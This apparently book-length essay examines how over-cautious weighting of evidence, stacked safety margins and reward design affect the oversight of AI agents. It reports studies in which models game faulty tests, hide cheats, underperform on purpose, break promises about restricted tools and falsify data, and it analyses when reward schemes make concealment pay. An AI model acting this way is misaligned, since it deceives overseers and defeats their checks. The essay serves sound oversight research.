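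## What systematic over-caution costs

Training a model only on rejected answers barely improved its first attempts. People who distrust good news can also learn too little from it. If they discount it heavily enough, they will eventually reject a good agent, and more evidence will only make them surer of the mistake. They may also guard against the wrong dangers.

### How much weight a pass must keep

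Suppose a developer tests a new coding agent on a series of tasks to find out whether it is good or bad. The tests are right 90% of the time, so a good agent passes nine in ten and a bad one passes one in ten. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. In ten tests, a good agent typically passes nine and fails one, which multiplies the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million.

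Now suppose the developer distrusts passes and gives them only a fraction *w* of their proper weight, as in the formula from *Belief updating* that weights good and bad news separately. A pass then multiplies the odds by 9 to the power *w*, and ten typical tests multiply them by 9 to the power 9*w* − 1. The odds rise only if *w* is more than one ninth. For tests that are right a share *q* of the time, the average change in the logarithm of the odds after each test of a good agent is

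$$\big[q\,w-(1-q)\big]\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad w>\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If the tests are right 70% of the time, passes must keep more than three sevenths of their weight. The table shows how ten typical tests of a good agent change the odds that it is good.

| Tests are right | Minimum weight for a pass | Odds multiplied by, at full weight | At half weight | At one fifth |
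| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 0.11 | 43 million | 2,187 | 5.8 |
| 70% of the time | 0.43 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 60% of the time | 0.67 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

When good news gets less than the minimum weight, more testing makes a developer's beliefs about a good agent less accurate. With the 90% tests and a weight of 0.1, a developer who starts at even odds will believe after 100 typical tests that a good agent has only a 10% chance of being good. After 200 tests, the developer will put that chance at 1%.

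Noisier tests leave less room for discounting passes, because a good agent fails them more often and has fewer passes to make up for each failure. Bayes' rule already gives a pass from a poor test less weight. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 9 if the tests are right 90% of the time, but by only 1.5 if they are right 60% of the time. Overseers may be tempted to distrust passes most when a test is poor, but any such discount comes on top of the one Bayes' rule already makes.

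A developer who gives passes more than the minimum weight will reach the right conclusion, but slowly. With the 70% tests, it takes about 14 typical results to become 99% sure that a good agent is good if passes count at full weight, and about 108 if they count at half weight. Exaggerating failures has the same effect as discounting passes, since the direction in which belief moves depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A developer who takes passes at face value but counts each failure two and a half times would also eventually reject a good agent on the 70% tests.

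None of this applies to a discount that the evidence supports. If an agent turns half of its failures into passes, a pass is weaker evidence, and a developer who discounts it accordingly is weighting it correctly.

### When every step adds a margin

Regulators have argued for decades about what happens when several people each add some caution to an estimate. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a pollutant's cancer risk by multiplying the amount released, people's exposure to it and the risk per unit of exposure. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that the EPA chose a high value at almost every step. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and its estimates of the highest individual risk assumed that someone spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. It also relied on the most sensitive animals tested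 and counted their benign tumours as well as malignant ones.

Each choice might be defensible by itself, but the margins multiply. A software team might estimate the harm from letting an agent release its own code by multiplying the chance of a fault, the chance that the tests miss it, the chance that the monitor misses it, the number of users affected and the harm to each user. If a different person doubles the expected value of each factor to be safe, the result is 32 times too high.

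Suppose instead that everyone uses the 95th percentile, which the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The five factors are independent and equally variable, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each margin is then 1.645 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, and the five add up to 8.2. But the standard deviation of the total is only √5, or 2.24, times that of one factor, because high and low values partly cancel. The estimate is therefore 8.2/2.24, or about 3.7, standard deviations above the median, which puts it near the 99.99th percentile and leaves the truth about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being higher.

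Some critics of the EPA had calculated that a risk estimate built from five cautious factors has only a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low, by multiplying together a 5% chance for each factor. Finkel (1989), who defends cautious estimates in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, shows that this is wrong because it counts only cases in which all five factors are too low. A single factor that is far too low can outweigh four that are too high.

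Finkel's main point is that an estimate can be very unlikely to be too low without being far above the average. When a quantity could be many times larger than expected, a few extreme possibilities raise its average. In the table, the product of the five medians is 1.

| Each factor's 95th percentile, as a multiple of its median | Average of the product | 95th percentile of the product | Product of the five 95th percentiles |
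| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 134 | 172 | 100,000 |
| 25 | 14,400 | 1,340 | 9.8 million |

In the last row, an overseer who used the 95th percentile of the product would *underestimate* the average harm by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying the five separate percentiles overestimates the average in every row, by a factor of about 20 in the first and several hundred in the others. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* argues that a long chain of cautious steps can produce an estimate below the average. That is true if each 95th percentile is below its own average, but under the same assumptions this requires each percentile to be more than 220 times the corresponding median.

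Nichols and Zeckhauser agree with Finkel on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nichols and Zeckhauser want decisions to rest on the average rather than the most likely value. If a chemical has a 90% chance of causing one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance of causing ten, they would use 1.9. Finkel also considers the average sensible if larger errors do more harm, but would go higher if underestimating is worse than overestimating. Finkel argues that choosing the 95th percentile means treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. This matches the earlier threshold formula, which gives 5% for that ratio. But if five people each choose the 95th percentile for their own factor, the combined estimate treats an underestimate as about 8,500 times as bad as an overestimate, although none of them chose that ratio.

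### Caution in the wrong place

Uneven safety margins can do more damage than large ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If regulators overestimate the greater danger twofold and the lesser one tenfold, the lesser danger will look two and a half times as large as the greater one, and they will control the wrong substance. An engineering manager with time for only one review faces the same problem if the security team doubles its risk estimates and the data team multiplies its by ten.

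When the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985, it expected 150,000 fewer children to have potentially hazardous lead levels, and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that the change might increase benzene, which causes cancer. The lead figures covered only harm documented at or near existing exposures, whereas the benzene figures were extrapolated from exposures more than 1,000 times higher. This mismatch didn't change the decision because the lead benefits were so large, and even the cautious extrapolation put cancers from service-station benzene at fewer than four a year.

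Finkel accepts that cautious rules can rank risks in the wrong order, and adds that they discourage research. If an agency always uses the animal test with the most alarming result, a company that has one test has little reason to pay for another, because a second test can raise the risk estimate but not lower it. An overseer who always goes by the most pessimistic of several monitors gives developers the same reason not to add another monitor.

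There are also good arguments for using a high estimate. One is that it can be more stable than a best estimate. Finkel discusses two hypothetical laboratories whose animal tests differ by a single tumour. Their best estimates of the risk at a low dose differ by a factor of 174, but their upper estimates differ by only 25%. A best estimate from a handful of agent runs could be just as unstable. Another argument is that the margin in a high estimate can make up for dangers missing from the calculation. The EPA's method ignored differences between people, although Finkel cites evidence that one person in 20 might be about 25 times as susceptible to cancer as the average person.

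An assumption isn't cautious just because people call it cautious. The standard way of extrapolating from high doses to low ones was considered cautious, but for vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, it gave a risk nine times lower than tests at low doses did. On the other hand, Finkel notes in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, that all the reassessments proposed by then had lowered the estimated risk, usually about tenfold. He suspects that this sample is biased, because companies pay for much of the research and have more interest in finding a lower number.

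Over-caution is hard to correct partly because its victims are hard to see. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US drug regulator worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about holding back useful ones, partly to avoid blame. A developer who rejects an agent's good work without looking further will likewise never discover the mistake. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance, because doing nothing also creates risks. If a developer holds back an agent's security fix, for instance, the old flaw stays in place.

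### Accounting's long experiment

Accountants have for centuries required stronger proof of gains than of losses. An old maxim in the field is to anticipate no profit but all losses. Managers usually know more about a company than its investors do, and their pay may depend on its results, so their good news raises the same doubts as an agent's report of its own success.

Basu (1997) measured this difference in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings* by comparing companies' reported earnings with their share prices. Share prices move when investors learn something, whether or not an accountant would accept it as proven. Basu found that earnings in the same period were two to six times as sensitive to falls in the share price as to rises. For example, a company's accounts tend to show a fall in the value of its factory soon, but may not show a rise until the company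 sells the factory.

Jackson, Shan and Taylor (2020), in *Asymmetric Timeliness in Earnings*, found that the practice persisted across industries in US companies from 1970 to 2019. Basu's statistical method has drawn many criticisms, but the three researchers got the same result with an alternative that compares changes in earnings from one year to the next. They also split earnings into market-wide, industry-wide and company-specific parts. Almost all the extra sensitivity to bad news was in the company-specific part, which outsiders find hardest to check.

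This is some support for discounting good news selectively. If outsiders can verify a gain, they have little reason to demand extra proof. But the survival of a practice doesn't prove that it leads to better decisions, and Jackson and colleagues also found signs that its drawbacks have grown. Before 1990, good news for a company tended to go with higher earnings in the same year. In later decades that link disappeared and then reversed. They attribute this to a growing number of companies that report losses while their share prices rise. A software company, for example, usually has to deduct its research spending at once, even if the research is creating something valuable, so investing more makes its results look worse.

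Cautious accounts can also mislead by moving profit from one year to another. Suppose a company earns $100 million in each of two years. In the first, it sets aside $30 million more than it needs for possible losses, so it reports $70 million. In the second, it releases the money and reports $130 million. Investors see profit rise by 86% when the company earned the same amount in both years. If its real profit had fallen to $80 million in the second year, it would have reported $110 million, and investors would still have seen growth. Similarly, if an overseer marks down a new agent's scores and later drops the discount, the scores will rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

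The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes rules that companies in many countries follow, used to tell companies to exercise "prudence", meaning caution in uncertain estimates so as not to overstate assets or income. It removed the word from its guidance in 2010. The IFRS Foundation's *Prudence* (2014), a paper by the board's staff, gives two reasons: prudence would bias the accounts, and understating assets now often leads to overstated performance later.

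Many investors and companies wanted prudence back. They argued that managers are naturally optimistic, that investors care more about losses than gains, and that companies shouldn't pay dividends or bonuses out of profits they have not yet made. The staff recommended restoring prudence only to counteract optimism, so that the accounts as a whole would be neutral, and rejected deliberate understatement. They said local law and the people who set pay should determine what dividends and bonuses are safe to pay out. An overseer of AI agents also needs to separate judging what is true from deciding what is safe to do.

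Prudence returned in 2018 in that limited sense. Under the new text, prudence does not imply a need for asymmetry, according to Disclosure Hub's *The IASB's conceptual framework* (2018). A later IFRS Foundation paper, also called *Prudence*, calls the two ideas "cautious prudence", which applies equally to gains and losses, and "asymmetric prudence", which does not. Some individual rules remain asymmetric. If one company sues another and will probably win, the defendant records the loss, but the claimant can't record its gain until it is virtually certain.

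### Alarms that nobody checks

An overseer who wants to miss nothing can make a monitor more sensitive, but people have limited time to respond to its alarms. They also tend to react more slowly, or stop reacting, when most alarms are false. This *alarm fatigue* is a familiar problem in hospitals, and it also occurs in factories when safety systems trip without cause.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 10 of them contain serious trouble. A reviewer has time to examine 60 alarms properly, and the monitor doesn't show which are most urgent.

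| Monitor | Real trouble flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Trouble the reviewer finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags 95% of trouble and 5% of good runs | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 9.5 |
| Flags 99% of trouble and 20% of good runs | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 2.9 |

The more sensitive monitor misses less, but a reviewer using it finds less than a third as much trouble, even without getting tired or careless. If the monitor ranked its alarms, the reviewer could start with the most suspicious ones, and the drop would be much smaller.

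The same thing can happen to warnings from people. Nichols and Zeckhauser predict that officials who learn that risk estimates are always inflated will discount them and rely more on what is affordable or politically convenient. Officials then can't tell an accurate warning from an inflated one.

Asking a person to approve everything an agent does has a similar weakness. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and its user has an hour to review the requests, each one gets 18 seconds. If it asks only about the ten actions that would be hardest to undo, each gets six minutes.

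Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how people supervise agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that reviewing every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent, and that a pause button does little for someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee in one respect, because people become complacent when nearly everything works. They recommend adding interruptions at selected points and giving reviewers enough time, knowledge and authority to act on what they find.

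Their evidence consists of observations and cases rather than error rates, so an overseer can't use it to work out how many approval requests are too many. But their warning about complacency means cutting down on alarms isn't enough, because a reviewer who rarely sees failures may stop looking for them.

### Do people need a push towards caution?

Someone might accept all these drawbacks and still recommend distrust, arguing that people believe good news too easily. If so, a rule that discounts good news would only correct that bias.

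In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2016) defend a series of experiments that support this view. In the standard version, people estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery. They then learn how common the event is and estimate their own chance again. People generally change their estimates more when an event is rarer than they thought than when it is more common.

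Critics led by Shah argued that this could be an artefact. Suppose someone thinks their own risk of robbery is 10% and the average person's is 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The experimenters would count this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but it is actually good news because robbery is rarer than the person believed. The critics also ran simulations in which perfectly Bayesian people appeared biased, and found that real people seemed pessimistic about *pleasant* events.

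Garrett and Sharot answer each point. In two earlier studies that also asked people about the average risk, the bias remained after researchers reclassified the news. The simulations assumed that most people think they are at lower risk than others, but the values used didn't match real participants' answers. The critics had also made up the statistics for pleasant events, some of which were nearly certain, such as receiving a present at some point in life. Garrett and Sharot asked more than 200 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, to find out how common each event was. They used those rates in a new experiment and found a bias towards good news for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

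Their reply makes the bias more credible for events in people's own lives, but not necessarily for an overseer judging a machine. *Belief updating* found no such bias about money, and describes the field's results as highly varied, with some experiments finding a stronger response to bad news. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the forecasters who disliked ambiguity also seemed to give bad news more weight. For people like that, a rule of distrust would make an existing error worse.

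Even where the bias is real, the correction has to be the right size. A reviewer who gives passes one and a half times their proper weight should cut that weight by a third. If an organisation tells every reviewer to halve it, this reviewer will give passes 75% of their proper weight, which is safe with all the tests in the first table. A colleague with no bias will give them 50%, which is too low for tests that are right 60% of the time, so with those tests the colleague will eventually reject good agents.

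An organisation can find out which kind of reviewer it has by showing each reviewer test results from old cases, asking how likely the work is to be good, and comparing the answers with what happened. It should also check whether anyone has already made the correction. Some opponents of prudence told the IASB that investors know managers are optimistic and allow for it when they read the accounts. If the accountants had already allowed for it, those investors would be correcting the same bias a second time.

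## How the weights change what agents report

Unlike tests, an agent's own reports can change depending on how much weight a reviewer gives them, because training can teach the agent what follows from each kind of report. If bad news always leads to a low reward, training favours agents that report less of it, and the error rates the overseer measured earlier no longer apply.

### What makes an admission believable

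People tend to believe someone who admits a fault, because an innocent person would have little reason to do so. US courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they allow some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

By the same logic, an agent's admission of failure is strong evidence that it failed if agents rarely admit failure after succeeding. How often they make such false admissions depends partly on how admissions are penalized or rewarded. The rates in this table are invented.

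| Effect of an admission on the agent's reward | Failures admitted | Successes reported as failures | An admission multiplies the odds of failure by | A claim of success divides them by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large penalty | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 1.05 |
| Small penalty | 50% | 1% | 50 | 2 |
| Bonus if the admission is true | 95% | 1% | 95 | 20 |
| Bonus whether or not it is true | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 14 |

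Admissions of failure are equally believable in the first two rows. The larger penalty makes reports of success uninformative, because nearly every failure now ends with a claim of success. The overseer of the desktop agent that never declared failure had much the same problem.

In the last row, admissions become weak evidence. Some models confess falsely even without a bonus. In *Did you lie?* (2026), when asked about four traits that nobody had trained into it, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Even if Llama admitted to every trait it really had, an admission would multiply the odds that it had the trait by less than 6. A detailed confession isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted trait gave a specific, sinister-sounding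 confession. The wording of the question largely determined the details.

### When a penalty makes concealment pay

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tasks that it sometimes fails. A report of success earns 1 point, but the developer audits a share *v* of these reports, and a false one that the audit catches earns −1. An admitted failure earns *h*. After a failure, the agent gets *h* if it admits it and an average of (1 − *v*) − *v* if it claims success, so honesty pays when

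$$h>1-2v,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad v>\frac{1-h}{2}$$

| An admitted failure earns | Audit rate needed | Audit rate needed if audits catch only 60% of false reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| −0.5 | 75% | no rate is enough |
| −1 | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |

If the developer lowers the reward for admitting a failure from 0 to −0.5, the necessary audit rate rises from 50% to 75%. If the developer keeps auditing 60% of reports, the agent will stop admitting failures but will fail as often as before.

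The developer could instead punish false claims more heavily. If a false claim caught by an audit loses the agent 9 points and an admission earns nothing, an audit rate just above 10% is enough to make admitting failure the better choice. But agents also make false claims by mistake. If the penalty were 99 points and the audit rate 10%, an agent that was 90% sure of its work would gain nothing on average by claiming success. A less confident agent would do better to report failure, even if its work was probably good, so admissions would be less reliable evidence of failure.

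Announcing a review can also change what agents do, even without training. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests are faulty and a model can pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks by adding code that fitted the faulty test. This fell to 8 when Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 when the sentence said that a person would review the work, and to 1 when it simply told the model not to write special cases for tests. None of these sentences measurably affected how often the model passed the original tasks honestly.

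In a similar experiment with five models, Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that announcing a human audit had no clear effect. But when they told seven models that the specification took priority over the tests, cheating stopped in all 280 runs. These results suggest that developers should tell the agent exactly what they want before relying on the threat of an audit.

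### Paying for bad news

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how payments for good and bad news affect honesty during training. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns *r* if a check confirms this. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check. For a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always pays *b*. An honest attempt pays *pr* on average, where *p* is the chance that the model finds a valid input. Honesty should therefore survive if

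$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

They tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and mathematics problems, using seven combinations of model and task. No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because the models got better at supplying valid evidence. In one logic-puzzle condition with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, honesty collapsed in all four runs.

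For one coding model, *p* was 0.735, so the reward for a valid bug report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". By the same comparison, a developer who rewards both answers equally could make honesty worthwhile by auditing at least 27% of the functions that the model calls correct with hidden tests, and giving no reward for those that fail.

Rewarding bad news too heavily also did harm. With a ratio of 3, the two coding models called 55% and 48% of correct programs buggy, because training that favoured "buggy" on faulty programs also made them say it more often about correct ones. They recognised 93% and 87% of the faulty programs, so a report of "buggy" raised the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 1.7 or 1.8. A working example of the bug was still conclusive, since a correct program has none. An overseer who gives extra reward for bad news should therefore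 ask for evidence with it.

Models that learned in training to bluff on the logic puzzles still distinguished the cases internally. A simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activity before that training ranked a random pair of cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time afterward.

A model's beliefs about its grader may also matter. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model promised a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool. After training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion over honesty, the model broke its promise 87% of the time. It broke the promise far less often when the documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

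### What silence tells the overseer

An agent can also try to hide a failure by leaving it out, but this should not work if the agent could have proved good news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose an agent has a test score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. It can attach a log that proves the score, or say nothing. If the developer assumes that silent agents average 50, every agent with a higher score gains by attaching its log. Those that stay silent then average 25, so agents with scores above 25 also gain by disclosing. The same reasoning repeats until the developer treats silence as a score of 0. This happens even without a penalty for silence, as long as the developer draws the right conclusion from it.

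The result depends on several conditions, and an ordinary closing message from an agent violates some of them.

| Condition | An agent's unverifiable report |
| --- | --- |
| The agent can't fake the evidence | Fails: the agent can write "all tests pass" whether or not they do |
| The overseer knows that the agent has the information | Often fails: the agent may not have run the test or noticed the fault |
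| Disclosure costs the agent nothing | May fail if a judge prefers short, confident reports |
| The agent benefits if the overseer thinks well of the work | Usually holds, but not for an agent that hides an ability |
| The overseer treats silence with suspicion | Fails if an automatic reward ignores omissions |

When agents can't prove anything, a failed agent can copy what a successful one says. But some bad news can stay hidden even with perfect logs. Suppose an agent has no score a quarter of the time, for innocent reasons, and can't prove it has none. The developer should then treat silence as a score of about 33, and agents with lower scores will keep quiet. These are a third of the agents that have scores, and the developer can't tell them from the agents that don't.

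The overseer can leave agents less room to hide by requiring a test log for every task, and can prevent forgery by recording the log where the agent can't change it. Ghosh's system did this with a signed record of every command. Once every honest agent has a log, a missing log is bad news about the agent.

Asking a direct question may also help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't mention any of their 52 cheats while they worked, mostly because they wrote no visible text. When Ghosh asked for a final report after the task had ended, they admitted all 52, and a third Claude model admitted its three. Ozer and Nti found less disclosure in three models from other developers. In runs where these models cheated, they recognised the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. They may have been less open because they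 submitted their reports as part of the task rather than after it, but the two studies also tested different models.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove the penalty for admitting a fault. In its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user, then receives a further message requesting a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

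In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

The model could in principle fool the confession judge too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can point to the cheat, which is easy to verify. Honesty has the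 higher expected reward if the judge confirms true confessions more than half the time.

In one experiment that supports this, a model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the weak model that graded it was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count, and fooled the grader more and more often. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

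Almost all the failures that the model didn't confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes it hadn't noticed. A confession that lists no faults is therefore better evidence against deliberate cheating than against honest error. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions people ask but not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

They also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, so few of the extra admissions seem to have been false. When it had behaved badly, after training it more often admitted this outright instead of saying it was unsure, which could mean its confessions became more thorough rather than more honest. Results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying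 to avoid a high score.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested admissions under more pressure. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the original and trained models goals, such as sharing a user's location, and told them to keep these secret. The original model always denied having a secret goal, but the trained one nearly always admitted it when asked directly, and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. In longer questioning, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. It pursued the secret goals as successfully as the original model did. The goals came from instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would admit to goals acquired in training.

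Newer models report their work more accurately, though not necessarily because of confession training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in tests chosen to tempt them. It also failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often. But Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misconduct than that of earlier models, so overseers have one less way to check its reports. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned afterwards.

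### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has separated reporting from punishment since the 1970s. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

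NASA removes names from reports before it shares what it learns from them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations aren't protected. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen. Similarly, an overseer who stops penalising admissions and then receives more of them shouldn't conclude that the agents have got worse.

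OpenAI's confession training goes further, because it protects admissions of deliberate cheating too. It therefore does nothing to deter cheating, so the developer has to deter it in another way, such as with hidden tests. The developer also needs to keep the penalty separate from the admission, since penalising whatever a monitor sees can teach a model to hide misconduct instead of stopping it. AI companies face a similar choice about their own bad news. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a framework OpenAI adopted in September 2026 for publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models even before it has explained or fixed the problem.

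A developer can believe an admission immediately, undo the agent's change and fix the fault without lowering the agent's reward. But a training system may penalize admissions without anyone intending it. If it records an admitted failure as a failed task and an unaudited claim of success as a completed one, the agent scores a point less for admitting a failure than for claiming success.

The developer could instead audit tasks at random and give a reward of 0.5 for every unaudited task, whatever the agent reports. An audited task earns 1 if the work is good and 0 if it is bad, plus 0.2 if the report was accurate. Admitting a failure then earns more on average than claiming success, at any audit rate above zero. Under the earlier scheme, when admissions earned nothing, the developer had to audit more than half the claims of success to achieve this. But good work now earns extra only if the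 developer audits it. If the developer audits 5% of tasks, doing a task well instead of badly raises the average reward by only 0.05.
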